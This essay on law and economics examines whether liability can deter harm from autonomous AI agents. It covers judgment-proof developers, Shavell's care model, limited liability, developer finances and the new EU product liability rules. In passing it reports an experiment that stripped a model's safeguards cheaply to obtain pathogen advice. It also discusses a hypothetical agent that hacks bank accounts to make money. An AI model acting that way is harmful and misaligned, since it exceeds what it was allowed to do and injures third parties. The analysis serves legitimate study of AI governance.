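# Superintelligent AI as a Systemic Risk to Economic and Legal Systems

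## The argument and the terms it uses

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused to others. It works fairly well for ordinary accidents, because the person who did the damage or their insurer pays, and the prospect of paying gives people a reason to be careful. Some scholars of law and economics, the field that studies how legal rules change behaviour, argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could stop liability from working. An AI system that acts with little human direction might cause more harm than anyone responsible for it could pay for, and people who will never pay in full have less reason to take care. In the most extreme version of the argument, unregulated AI could wipe out the human race. Milder versions require only a small company with very little money and a badly supervised AI product.

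### What liability is for

Lawyers and economists usually give liability two purposes, compensation and deterrence. Compensation moves a loss from the victim to whoever caused it. Deterrence means that people who expect to pay for an accident will spend money and effort to avoid it. Either can be achieved without the other. A firm deterred by liability might take every sensible precaution, cause a disaster anyway and go bankrupt, leaving the victims with nothing. Or a public fund might pay every victim in full while the firm at fault carried on as before.

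Economists explain deterrence through the idea of an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the activity that causes it. A bar that plays loud music late at night earns money while keeping its neighbours awake. If the owner had to pay them for their lost sleep, he or she would turn the music down, close earlier, or decide that the takings were worth the payment. Noam Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, finds the same pattern in AI tools that write computer code. If the code has a security hole, the people who suffer most are the users of the finished program, who never used the tool and have little recourse against its maker.

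Legal systems make people pay for harm under different conditions. Under negligence, someone who causes harm pays only if they failed to take reasonable care. A shopkeeper is liable if a customer slips on oil that has been on the floor all morning, but probably not if the customer slips ten seconds after the bottle breaks. Strict liability applies regardless of care, so in many places a dog's owner pays for a bite however well they trained and fenced the dog. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from defective goods, such as a toaster that catches fire because of bad wiring. The claimant must show a defect, which is easy enough with a burnt wire but much harder with software that learned its behaviour from data.

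Liability law also doesn't cover every kind of loss. Mitja Kovac (2021) notes in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* that fault-based liability in Europe protects life, health, freedom of movement and private property, but that only some legal systems extend it to purely economic interests. A worker who loses a month's wages because a payment network went down has suffered no injury or property damage, so in some countries that worker may have no claim, however rich the defendant is.

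### Agents and superintelligence

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions to pursue a goal with little or no human direction at each step. For example, a system that compares fares, books a seat and pays for it is an agent, but a chatbot that only suggests a flight is not. As of 2026, companies sell agents that write and run software, search the web and operate other programs over long chains of steps. In its guidance on agents, the European Commission treats a model's autonomy and tool use as factors that can determine whether the EU places the model in its highest-risk class of general-purpose models.

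Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, and there is no agreed example of one. The argument depends on it less than the word's prominence suggests. Kovac opens his article with super-intelligent AI, but by "artificial intelligence" he means any autonomous system that can learn, make decisions and adapt, and whose behaviour humans do not entirely control. A system can meet that description without being cleverer than a person. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is broader still. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "AI system" to include machines with "varying levels of autonomy". Superintelligence matters mainly for the most extreme harms, the end of the legal order or of humanity.

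### Where the argument comes from

The worry about defendants who cannot pay predates the worry about AI. Kovac traces it to Summers, who wrote about the "disappearing defendant" in 1983, and to the economist Steven Shavell, who published "The Judgment Proof Problem" in 1986. A judgment-proof party cannot pay the damages a court could award, so the threat of damages does not fully deter it. In 1984, Shavell had compared liability with safety regulation as ways of controlling risk, and scholars still frame the choice for AI in roughly the same way.

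Early legal writing on AI criticised the courts for other reasons. Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) compared the common-law tort system (the judge-made law of civil wrongs) with a specialised AI agency, and listed "incrementalism" and "misaligned incentives" among the courts' weaknesses. Rachum-Twaig (2020) argued that neither negligence nor product liability is an adequate framework for AI-based robots, because their actions are almost inherently unforeseeable. This objection concerns whether a court can hold anyone liable for the harm, so it would apply even if every defendant could afford to pay damages.

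In *Judgement Proof Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, a short 2020 book with a chapter on superintelligent AI, Kovac applied the economics of insolvent defendants to autonomous systems and suggested that the debate over AI liability might be misdirected. In his 2021 article, he cautiously argues that if AI evolves in ways its designers did not intend, the limited means of the people and companies behind it "might undermine the deterrence and insurance goals" of tort law. He concludes that safety rules that apply before any harm occurs are the better tool, and he advises against making AI systems legal persons.

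Legal scholars in Canada and the United States reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. Kolt borrowed the term "black swan" from Nassim Taleb, who wrote about financial crises and used it for events that are rare, extreme in their impact and easy to explain only afterwards. Kolt applies it to the harm to society from the wide adoption of unsafe AI. He attributes this harm to a market failure in which developers race each other for performance but bear only a fraction of the cost when their products do damage. Also in 2024, Arbel, Tokson and Lin argued in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that governments should regulate AI as a technology, starting at the research stage, instead of waiting for particular uses to go wrong. Their argument depends less on who can pay for damage than on the nature of AI systems, and above all on the alignment problem, the unsolved difficulty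 of making such systems pursue their goals while respecting human values.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

For economists, systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads through connected parts until a whole system, such as the economy, stops working. In the standard example, one bank fails and cannot repay a second, which quickly sells assets to raise cash. The sale lowers the value of the same assets held by others, so banks that had nothing to do with the original mistake are also in trouble. Size alone does not make a risk systemic in this sense. A flood can ruin a town while the banks, insurers and suppliers around it keep working, and a million cases of petty fraud can occur without any of them causing another.

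The EU's AI Act has its own legal definition of "systemic risk". Under Article 3(65), in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the line of businesses that build on the model.

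The legal test starts from how capable the model is. Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces Article 51 of the EU AI Act. Under that article, a general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if a technical evaluation finds that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that an amending regulation of 2026 gave the EU's AI Office new enforcement powers.

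The two meanings overlap only partly. An economist would call a crude trading program that set off a run on the banks a systemic risk, but it would fall outside Article 3(65) because it is not a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists major accidents and serious consequences for public health among the systemic risks of general-purpose models, though an accident can be major without spreading to anything else. The copy of the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu also lists one risk that an economist would recognise as systemic, an event that starts a chain reaction affecting up to a whole city, field of activity or community. In Arbel and colleagues' title, "systemic regulation" refers to the level at which government acts. Below, "systemic risk" has the economists' meaning unless the AI Act is under discussion.

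### The argument in four steps

The different versions share a skeleton:

1. AI agents can cause very large or very widespread harm.
2. That harm can exceed what the people and firms responsible for the agent are able to pay.
3. The threat of liability then no longer produces enough care.
4. Something other than liability must supply the care that is missing.

The "widespread" half of the opening premise is easier to support than the "large" half. Arbel and colleagues point out that AI systems are easy to copy. Llama 2, a leading open model when they wrote, was a file of about 140 gigabytes that anyone could download on a home connection in a little over an hour. Every copy has the same flaws, and developers connect these systems to the internet, to infrastructure and to machines, so a flaw can do damage in many places at once. There is less evidence of large losses. Kolt cites the "flash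 crash" of 2010, in which automated trading systems set off a trillion-dollar fall in the American stock market. Prices recovered most of that fall the same day, and the programs were far simpler than present-day agents. The episode is decent evidence that automated systems can move an entire market within minutes, but it provides little evidence about lasting loss.

Whether compensation can cover the harm depends on who has to pay. A large developer can pay far more than a start-up that builds on the developer's model, and an individual user can pay almost nothing. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that suggests someone with little money could still gain the power to do great harm. The researchers took a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million and spent about $200 to remove its safeguards. The modified model then gave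 step-by-step advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Arbel and colleagues concede that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon, and the experiment involved misuse by people, not an agent acting on its own. Still, a person who can afford only $200 could not compensate the victims of an epidemic, even if a court ordered it.

The third step is economic. A firm with $1 million can lose at most $1 million in court, whether it causes $2 million of harm or $2 billion, so damages above its means add nothing to its caution. *Liability for Robots*, a paper in the same law-and-economics tradition, starts from the observation that robots are "potential tortfeasors" on whom legal threats have no effect. A driver can steer to avoid an accident when a tyre bursts, but the owner of a self-driving car can do little about defective code. The threat of a lawsuit therefore has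 to influence the people who design, sell and deploy the system, long before anything goes wrong.

Liability is only one reason for firms to be careful. They also worry about their reputation and their customers, and some of their staff have moral concerns. Kolt doubts that this is enough, because a developer that slows down for safety can lose ground to one that does not. He cites an interview study of the "impact statements" that a leading AI conference began requiring from authors in 2020. The study found that the statements had not seriously addressed the spread of dangerous technology. He gives more credit to guidelines that three developers published in 2022, parts of which some of them later followed. This evidence is several years old, and it supports the view that developers take some care without liability, but probably less than the risk warrants.

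The last step needs the most scrutiny, because showing that liability falls short does not show that any alternative does better. "Something else" could mean compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, criminal law or direct safety rules. Kovac favours safety rules but warns that regulators have limited knowledge of the risk and of the cost of reducing it.

### Three thresholds of harm

"More than those responsible can pay" covers very different disasters, from a data breach at a start-up to human extinction. Proving that a start-up cannot pay for a breach proves nothing about extinction, and unpaid damage from breaches remains a problem even for someone who finds talk of extinction absurd.

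The lowest threshold is harm that costs more than one firm can pay. Suppose a ten-person company with $2 million in assets sells an agent that corrupts a hospital group's records, at a cost of $50 million. The company folds and the hospitals go mostly unpaid, though a large insurer could cover the loss. Such harm doesn't require superintelligence and barely affects the rest of the economy. Even widespread harm can fall below this threshold. The credit agency Equifax survived a breach that compromised the financial records of 143 million consumers, an example Kolt cites in arguing that damage from flaws in common software may be incalculable.

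The next threshold is harm that exceeds the means of insurers and states. Insurers would run out first, since they can pay only from their reserves and whatever cover they have bought from others. A government can tax and borrow, and one with its own currency can in principle always create the money to pay victims. But if the disaster has wiped out the factories, power stations or skilled workers needed to produce what victims would buy, that money will be worth little to them. Kolt's remark that a single company or insurer may be unable to compensate for some harms supports the first threshold and part of this one, but it does not show that states would fail too.

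The highest threshold is harm that leaves no legal order. Extinction would cross it, and Arbel and colleagues name existential risk as their worst case. A lasting collapse of government would also cross it, even if most people survived. Victims would have no court to sue in, and no one would enforce judgments from the old courts. A developer weighing the risk beforehand would know that no one could ever collect damages for the harm.

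## Why a firm that cannot pay takes too little care

Even while the courts are still open, liability can become a much weaker deterrent, because a firm can lose only what it owns. In *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), Summers modelled how this limit affects the care people take, leaving out liability insurance and assuming that people consider only their average gains and losses. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell added insurance and the earlier decision whether to do something risky at all.

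Economists long used "disappearing" and "judgment-proof" as synonyms. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating disappearing injurers, who are not caught, from judgment-proof injurers, who cannot pay. Someone who anonymously releases a downloaded AI agent might be both. A large AI company is easy to find, so the problem is that it may be unable to pay for the harm it causes.

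### How much care a firm chooses

Kovac reproduces a short version of Shavell's model, which applies under strict liability. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm the accident would do. A firm that must pay for all the harm wants to minimize x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected cost of accidents. The first dollars spent on care usually prevent the most expected harm, and the firm keeps spending until the last dollar prevents just one dollar of it. This happens where -p'(x)h = 1. Here p'(x) is the rate at which the chance of an accident changes as spending rises, and it is negative because care makes accidents rarer.

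If the firm's assets, y, are smaller than the harm, h, the firm can lose only y. It then minimises x + p(x)y and stops where -p'(x)y = 1, so it spends less on care than it would if it could pay for the whole harm. If its assets equal a tenth of the harm, a dollar of care that prevents $5 of expected harm saves the firm only 50 cents, and the firm won't spend it.

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI developer runs a system that could cause a disaster costing $1,000 billion. If the developer spends nothing on care, the chance of disaster is 2%, and each billion dollars it spends cuts the remaining chance by about 63%. The chance of disaster is therefore p(x) = 0.02e^(-x), where x is spending on care in billions of dollars.

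A developer able to pay the whole $1,000 billion stops spending on care when 0.02e^(-x) × 1,000 = 1. It spends about $3.0 billion (the natural logarithm of 20), which cuts the chance of disaster to 0.1%. For a developer with only $100 billion, 100 replaces 1,000 in the equation, so it spends about $0.69 billion and leaves a 1% chance of disaster. It spends $2.3 billion less on care than the first developer, but the average harm is $9 billion higher. A developer with less than $50 billion spends nothing, because even the first dollar of care would save it less than a dollar.

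### Why negligence does better

Under a negligence rule, the last bit of care needed to meet the legal standard can be worth a great deal to a firm, because a firm that takes due care owes nothing even if the disaster happens. Under strict liability, care only lowers the chance of having to pay.

Suppose the court sets due care at $3.0 billion. For a developer with $100 billion in assets, the cheapest way to fall short of that standard costs $1.69 billion: $0.69 billion in precautions plus an expected loss of $1 billion from a 1% chance of losing everything. The developer therefore ignores the standard. Carelessness costs more as the developer's assets grow, and it costs as much as due care when assets reach about $368 billion ($1,000 billion divided by e). Above that level, the developer complies. Under strict liability, a firm with $368 billion in assets would spend only about $2.0 billion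 on care.

| Developer's assets | Care under strict liability | Chance of disaster | Care under negligence | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40bn | nothing | 2% | nothing | 2% |
| $100bn | $0.69bn | 1% | $0.69bn | 1% |
| $300bn | $1.8bn | 0.33% | $1.8bn | 0.33% |
| $400bn | $2.1bn | 0.25% | $3.0bn | 0.1% |
| $1,000bn | $3.0bn | 0.1% | $3.0bn | 0.1% |

This advantage depends on the court knowing the right level of care and being able to tell whether the firm took it. Both are difficult when an AI system behaves in ways nobody foresaw.

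Shavell also assumes that care is an effort with a money equivalent and does not use up the firm's assets, so the full y remains for the victims. Real safety work costs cash, and MacMinn (2002) found in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that this can reverse the ranking, with strict liability producing more care than negligence. A firm that expects to be liable would have lost part of that cash in court anyway, which lowers the effective cost of care. The reduction is small for rare disasters. With a 1% chance of disaster it is about 1%, and in the invented example it raises the threshold only from $368 billion to about $370 billion.

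### Too much risky activity and too little insurance

A firm also has to decide whether to run the dangerous system at all. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company's own expected penalty is small. The hypothetical developer with $100 billion faces the same incentive. Its spending on care and its own expected loss total $1.69 billion, so it will run the system if it expects to earn more than that. The total cost, including the cost to victims, is about $10.7 billion. If the system earns $5 billion, the developer gains but society loses, even though a careful firm could have run the same system at a total cost of about $4.0 billion and left society better off.

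A negligence rule does not solve this problem, even for a rich firm. A developer that spends the required $3.0 billion pays nothing towards the remaining $1 billion of average harm. It will therefore run a system that earns $3.5 billion, although its full cost, including that harm, is $4.0 billion.

Insurance could help, because a fully insured firm pays for all of the average harm through its premium. But a firm with few assets has little reason to buy it. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover. 70% of the premium pays for harm that person would never have paid for without insurance. In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about average outcomes buys no cover under strict liability. A firm that dislikes risk buys none until its assets pass a critical level. Above that level, it buys full cover if the insurer can see how careful it is. If the insurer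 can't, the firm buys only partial cover and generally takes the wrong amount of care.

AI developers carry little insurance. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering paying claims with its investors' money. This is weak support for Shavell, though, because insurers had refused to sell comprehensive cover. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic telling investors in 2026 that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that "self-insures" still has only its own assets to pay with, so self-insuring does not change y in Shavell's model.

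### Limited liability and subsidiaries

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but do not have to pay its debts, so a company can run out of money while its owners remain rich. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC as investors in a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares. If Anthropic caused more harm than it could pay for, those companies could lose their investment, but victims could not normally collect from the investors' other assets.

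A parent company can use the same rule to reduce its own exposure. If a firm with $1,000 billion moved the dangerous system from the invented example into a subsidiary with $40 billion, the threat of damages would no longer give either company a reason to spend anything on care. A subsidiary with few assets is also cheap to set up. Shavell noted in 1986 that American state laws typically set no minimum starting capital, and that Kentucky had abolished a requirement of $1,000. The law allows this arrangement, but that is not evidence that any AI developer has used it.

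Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make shareholders pay. Shavell expects this to reduce risk when the shareholders have assets of their own and can control what the company does. A parent company usually meets both conditions, but someone with 50 shares in a listed AI developer has no control over its safety work, and the threat of liability would mostly discourage them from investing. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines rules that would keep poorly funded firms out of dangerous activities, though these rules can also exclude firms that would have done more good than harm.

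### What AI developers could pay

The largest independent AI developers are rich. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026), Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026. Most of the $80.7 billion net loss was an accounting charge that arose largely because investors valued the company more highly. Its operating loss for the half-year was $693 million. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts the company's own proceeds at about $79.4 billion. Together with the private sale, these sums come to roughly $237 billion, before subtracting whatever Anthropic has spent since June.

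OpenAI has less money than Anthropic and is spending it faster. It had more than $100 billion in liquid funds at the end of September, according to cash.ch's *Presse* (2026), which cites The Information. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. Its operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion including stock-based pay, compared with $567 million for Anthropic. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives a lower figure for OpenAI, $10.9 billion. All the OpenAI numbers come from press reports of private documents or unnamed sources, so they are less certain than those in Anthropic's public filing.

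Both companies can pay large ordinary claims. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which its insurance did not fully cover, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The settlement was little more than 1% of its liquid funds in June. But neither company has enough liquid funds to cover a $1,000 billion disaster. Counting only those funds, both fall below the $368 billion threshold in the invented example, so neither liability rule would lead them to take full care. The curve behind that threshold is made up and does not show what these companies actually spend on safety.

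Victims would also have to share the company's money with its other creditors. Anthropic has promised at least $265.6 billion in fixed or minimum payments for computing and infrastructure up to June 2030, IBTimes UK reports, and the Korea Times puts its total computing commitments at nearly $900 billion. If the company failed, suppliers could claim alongside the victims, and any lenders with security over particular assets would usually be paid first. Sellers also mentions "uncapped indemnities", which are promises to cover others' losses without limit. A disaster could trigger many of these indemnities just as victims sued.

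### Whether a trillion-dollar valuation would survive

Investors value these companies at far more than the cash they hold. Anthropic's shares opened on 19 November at a price that valued it at about $2 trillion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Dina reports that by early December its value had fallen to $1.4 trillion, and OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If those sums counted as assets, both developers could pay for the $1 trillion disaster and would have an incentive to take full care.

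But a valuation is an estimate of future profits, and a company can't compensate victims with profits it hasn't earned yet. It would have to borrow against them or sell new shares. After a disaster that left it owing $1 trillion, buyers of those shares would know that their money was going straight to the victims. The valuation can also change quickly for much smaller reasons. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that in October, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of learning some financial details.

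A developer might keep some of its value after an AI disaster, since its software and staff could survive, and a bankruptcy court could give the victims shares in the reorganised company. Those shares might be worth a lot if the cause were a single mistake that engineers could fix, but sales might stop altogether if the disaster showed that the product was unsafe. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access to two of its most advanced models for several weeks in June 2026 while it reworked their safeguards. That halt was temporary, and it did not come with a trillion-dollar liability. Victims of a disaster seem unlikely to collect anything close to the developer's earlier valuation.

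If a disaster wipes out $1.4 trillion of a company's value, its shareholders lose that amount even if the victims receive none of it. Managers who expect such a loss have a reason to prevent the disaster that does not depend on any court. In the invented example, a possible loss of $1.4 trillion would lead the firm to spend about $3.3 billion on care, slightly more than the ideal amount. A judgment-proof company, one that cannot fully compensate its victims, can therefore still have a strong financial reason to be careful.

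This works less well for larger disasters. If the harm were $10 trillion, the ideal spending on care would be about $5.3 billion, but the same firm would still spend only $3.3 billion. The chance of disaster would then be about 0.07% instead of 0.01%.

### Reputation, prison and personal danger

Much of a developer's reputation is already included in its valuation, because investors count future sales to customers who trust it when they price the shares. The firm would lose those sales in bankruptcy anyway, so adding reputation to the $1.4 trillion would count the same loss twice. Reputation also encourages care only if people react to incidents. Anthropic's filing cited recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of AI acting in unintended ways, the Hindustan Times reports, and investors still bought the shares less than a month later, so smaller incidents evidently do not destroy a developer's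 value. A firm that is running out of money also has less of a future to protect, and the race between developers that worries Kolt rewards whoever releases first.

Criminal law can punish people whose companies have no money to pay damages. Shavell suggests that the fear of prison might persuade someone to take care who would not do so if only assets were at stake, though he adds that punishment is costly for society. Guilt is difficult to prove in AI cases because serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, and a manager can say that nobody expected the system to behave as it did. That defence is harder to believe if the company warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But giving a general warning is very different from knowing that a particular system would do particular damage. Prison terms are also capped, so a manager who would face the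 longest sentence for a disaster costing $10 billion has no further legal reason to fear one costing $10 trillion.

Managers also have their own money at risk. The Korea Times estimates that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six co-founders hold stakes worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they also control the company through a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. They can choose caution even if other shareholders object, and Amodei has promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems are safe. Mowshowitz is sceptical, because he reads the filing as showing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and that it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The founders' shares give them a strong reason to avoid a disaster that would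 ruin the company, but those shares also rise in value when Anthropic gets ahead of its rivals.

A disaster large enough to threaten everyone would also threaten the firm's managers, and bankruptcy would not protect them from it. This is probably the best reason to expect some care even when the threat of damages does not deter them. But managers who consider only the danger to themselves and their families ignore nearly all of the harm such a disaster would do. Many disasters, such as an attack on hospital computers in another country, would not endanger them at all. And managers who believe that a rival will soon build the same dangerous system may conclude that by holding back they would lose the market without becoming much safer.

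## Who is liable when an AI agent acts in ways nobody foresaw

Even a developer that can afford to compensate the victims of a disaster may pay nothing, because the victims must first win in court. Suppose a user tells a general-purpose AI agent to make money, and the agent hacks into other people's bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), who give this example in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think the developer could plausibly be liable under existing American law if it failed to take reasonable precautions. But the account holders would have to prove a lot, and the agent's autonomy makes most of it harder to prove.

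### What the victims have to prove

In a negligence case, the account holders would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, which is usually the easy part. American law gives everyone a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. The duty protects anyone the activity foreseeably puts at risk, including people who never bought the product.

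Someone suing the developer for negligence would have to show a breach, meaning that the developer was careless. Courts often judge this by safety laws and industry standards, but there are few of either for advanced AI, and almost no earlier cases. A developer could also follow every existing standard and still release an agent that does something no test had looked for.

Under product liability, the victims would have to prove a defect instead of carelessness. Kovac cites the legal scholar Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, who expects this to be too difficult in most cases involving algorithms. Gerhard Wagner, whom Kovac also cites, points to one reason. A self-driving car might prevent most of the crashes that human drivers cause, but miss a freak event that any human would have noticed. The car looks defective if the court compares it with a human driver in that one crash, and safe if the court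 compares their overall records.

Proving causation is even harder. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that people may never learn that an AI system helped to steal their bank passwords. Victims who do identify the agent must still connect the theft to something the developer did wrong. They might need to show that better testing would have revealed the problem, although even the engineers may be unable to explain why the agent acted as it did.

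A developer usually owes nothing for an injury that the court considers unforeseeable. Agents are useful partly because they find methods their users did not think of, so their developers can often claim that they did not foresee what an agent did. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept", and courts sometimes use it to reject claims that seem unfair to the defendant. Judges also sometimes limit liability because the total would be "enormous" or "indeterminate". The victims of a very large disaster might therefore lose in court because their combined losses are so large.

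*Digital Personhood* (Teubner, 2018) divides the new difficulties into three risks. The autonomy risk comes from decisions that software makes by itself, as in the bank example. The association risk comes from people and software working closely together. If a loan officer and an AI agent draft a decision together, dividing the blame can be laborious and arbitrary. The network risk comes from computer systems interacting with one another. For example, AI purchasing agents from a dozen hospitals might respond to each other's orders and create a drug shortage, even though each agent did what its maker intended.

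The network risk is the most relevant to harm that spreads through the economy. Teubner thinks it can make it difficult or impossible to identify the responsible actor and the chain of causes. Strict liability would not fix this, since victims would still have to prove who caused the harm.

### Why a rich developer might ignore unforeseeable harm

Kovac uses "judgment-proof" more broadly than Shavell did. In his wider sense, it also describes a developer that could pay but expects to escape liability because nobody could have foreseen what its system would do. As far as the courts are concerned, that developer can be indifferent to such behaviour. ("Judgment-proof" keeps its narrower meaning below.)

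A developer that might escape liability in court takes less care, much as one with too little money to pay does. Suppose a developer that causes a disaster has a probability q of losing in court, however careful it was. If it can pay in full, it minimises x + q × p(x)h and stops spending on care where -q × p'(x)h = 1. In the invented example of a $1,000 billion disaster, a developer with a 10% chance of losing in court spends about $0.69 billion on care, the same as a developer that is certain to lose but has only $100 billion. A developer with only $100 billion and a 10% chance of losing spends nothing.

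Kovac concedes that the harm may be foreseeable, because everyone knows that autonomous AI can behave in unexpected ways. The dispute is about how specifically a court describes the harm. Plenty of people could have predicted that an agent with internet access and instructions to make money might steal, even if nobody could have predicted that this agent would rob these accounts by this method. Courts in common-law countries usually ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, which helps the victims. Kovac's concession therefore weakens his argument considerably when the harm is familiar, such as fraud or hacking, but less when it is of a kind that nobody has described.

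The developer may also take useful precautions for other reasons. If it restricts an agent's access to bank accounts because it fears ordinary fraud claims, the restriction will prevent some unforeseeable thefts too. But that fear gives it little reason to search for undiscovered dangers. Searching could even make its legal position worse, since a developer that finds a danger can no longer claim it was unforeseen. Courts can reduce this problem by asking what the developer should have known as well as what it did know.

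Wagner would make the manufacturer liable because it is the cheapest avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The maker of a self-driving car, for example, can test and update its software or take the car off the road. According to Kovac, Wagner considers manufacturer liability "essential" to give manufacturers meaningful incentives to use available safety measures. This is a good reason not to excuse a developer merely because it could not predict each action. But manufacturer liability does not help victims if they can't prove their case or the developer can't pay.

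It is also less clear who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost when the system is an agent. The developer may not know, for example, that a company has given the agent the password to its payment system. National Law Review warned in September 2026 that responsibility "fragments" when a developer, an evaluation contractor and a customer control different parts of a system. Each can then argue that another should have prevented the harm.

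### Whether the AI itself should be liable

Another proposal is to make AI systems legal persons that, like companies, could own property and be sued. Victims could then sue the system that harmed them without having to find a careless human. The European Parliament raised the idea for the most advanced robots in a 2017 resolution.

Kovac argues that making an AI system a legal person would worsen the incentive problem. The system would probably have few assets, and its legal status could shield the people behind it. The people able to make it safer would then have less to lose, as when a company moves a dangerous operation into a poorly funded subsidiary. Lawmakers could require each AI system to hold capital or insurance, but they could impose the same requirement on developers without creating a new kind of legal person.

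Teubner supports only a limited legal status, with a different version for each of his three risks. For the autonomy risk, the law would treat the agent's misbehaviour as a breach of duty and hold the company using it liable, much as employers are liable for what their staff do. Kovac's objection is weak here because the company's assets remain available to the victims. But a statute could achieve the same result by making companies liable for what their agents do, without calling the agents persons.

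For the association risk, Teubner would treat the people and software as a single human-machine association, so a court would not have to divide the blame. For the network risk, the law would define a "risk pool" of connected systems and hold the pool liable. Victims of the drug shortage could then recover money without proving which agent caused it. But each member of a pool pays for only part of the harm it causes, which weakens its reason to be careful unless riskier members pay more.

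### The new European rules

The EU has changed its product liability rules instead of making AI systems legal persons. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states must adopt it into national law by 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. However, an AI system that changes substantially through an update or continuous learning counts as a new product from then on, so some older systems will later come under the new rules.

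The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly includes software among products. It makes manufacturers liable even when they are not at fault, but victims still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The closest the EU comes to answering Kovac is in Recital 32, one of the recitals that explain the directive's binding articles. It says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

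Victims also get help with proof. If they present a plausible claim, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the developer refuses. Even after disclosure, a case may be so technically complex that the defect or the causal link is excessively difficult to prove. The court must then presume whichever is too difficult to prove, if the victim shows that it is likely. Victims don't have to explain how the AI system works, but the developer can still rebut the presumption with evidence.

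Under the "development risk defence", the developer also escapes liability if it proves that the defect was undiscoverable given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test uses the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance. The test also covers the period in which the developer still controls the product, including any time when it can supply updates. A company that hosts its own agent would therefore probably lose the defence once researchers elsewhere had discovered the flaw.

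It's unclear how this defence fits with recital 32. In the bank example, the developer might prove that no one could have found the particular flaw that led the agent to steal, but could hardly claim that science was unaware of the agent's general ability to develop harmful behaviour. European courts will have to decide which of these is the defect. The outcome may also vary between countries, because member states can keep existing laws that exclude the defence, and can exclude it for specific categories of product if they can justify this in the public interest.

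The larger gap is that only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or corrupted data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work, data used even partly for work, and purely economic loss, so the people whose accounts the agent emptied would probably have no claim under it. If an agent corrupted a hospital group's records, a patient injured as a result could sue, but the hospitals could not use the directive to recover the cost of restoring the records. The new rules make it easier for individuals to win cases about unforeseen behaviour, but they do not cover most of the business losses that would make up an economic disaster.

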